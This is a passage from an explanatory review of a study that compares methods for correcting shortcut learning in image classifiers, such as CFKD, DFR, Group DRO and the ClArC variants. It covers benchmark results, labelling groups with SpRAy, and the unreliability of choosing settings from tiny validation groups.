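| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
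| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

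CFKD has the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine rows, and Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two. However, the background in Squares and the watermark in Smiling, the confounders in four of the rows, occupy their own pixels, so a mask could mark them. The results differ between these four rows and the five in which the confounder overlaps the object. These are the average gains over no correction for each group, in percentage points.

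| Rows and measure | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder beside the object, average group accuracy | 3 | 7 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
| Confounder overlaps the object, average group accuracy | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Confounder overlaps the object, worst group accuracy | 11 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 18 |

CFKD's lead over Group DRO shrinks from 23 points to 4 when the confounder overlaps the object, and CFKD falls slightly behind on the worst group, where RR-ClArC does best. Delzer and Bender chose each method's settings by average group accuracy or, for CFKD, by feedback accuracy, so the worst group figures are a less direct test. They also trained only one unrevised network for each row, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The Follicles test set has about 150 images. If its smallest group has about 12, one image in that group changes the average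 group accuracy by two points, which is more than CFKD's lead over DFR.

The study is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender co-invented the method and Delzer helped to extend it. The 2026 figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical to those in their 2025 paper for the five settings that both report, so they apparently come from the same runs. Most of the DFR figures differ. On Follicles, DFR scored 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026, a gap larger than most of the differences between methods on that dataset.

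The design also put DFR and Group DRO, the two methods that don't use explanations, at a disadvantage, as Delzer and Bender partly acknowledge. DFR's inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender used 32 images from the original training set, most of which the networks already classified perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already learned the shortcut. CFKD had an oracle trained on balanced data, while the other methods had only the confounded images and their group labels.

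In earlier work, Group DRO and DFR got better results when minority groups had hundreds of training images. Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks of robust training with mixed results. In some of them, ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. To their knowledge, none of these benchmarks includes CFKD or RR-ClArC. In 2025, Bender and colleagues varied the number of images and found that DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD with more data but still performed worse.

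### Where the group labels come from

Every method here except CFKD needs group labels, which someone must supply. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which sorts explanation maps into clusters. They got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. The table gives the share of correct labels in the group where SpRAy did worst, followed by the average group accuracy with correct labels and with SpRAy's labels.

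| Dataset | Correct labels in SpRAy's worst group | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
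| Follicles | 63.4 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on plots of the maps. They needed many attempts even though they knew what the confounder was. A developer who did not know this would probably not have found the same clusters.

Some of the failures revealed other irregularities in the data. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar across part of the picture, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. These may have been real, unplanned confounders, but the groupings did not provide the labels that the correction methods needed.

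### Two validation images

Wrong labels explain only part of the variation in the table. RR-ClArC did better on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's slightly faulty labels than with correct ones, which suggests that luck in choosing the settings played a part. Delzer and Bender chose the settings by average group accuracy on the validation images, which included only two images from each minority group in every dataset except Follicles.

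When a minority group has only two validation pictures, a network that classifies 30% of the group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both right. P-ClArC can be applied at 13 positions in the network, with a CAV from either class and of either of two kinds, which already gives 52 combinations. If all of them were this poor, about five would look perfect on that group. For asymmetric Blond, projecting after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but projecting after the sixth gave the best test result. For Follicles with SpRAy's labels, the validation scores of RR-ClArC's best candidates had no useful relation to their test scores, and the chosen network did worse than the unrevised one. DFR and Group DRO have few settings to choose, so a poor setting is less likely to look best by chance.

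Feedback accuracy avoids the need for minority images in the validation set, but it depends on a teacher who can judge the generated pictures. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst group accuracy by six points. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated slides but could not tell what had gone wrong, because they lacked the pathology training to judge whether altered tissue showed cancer.
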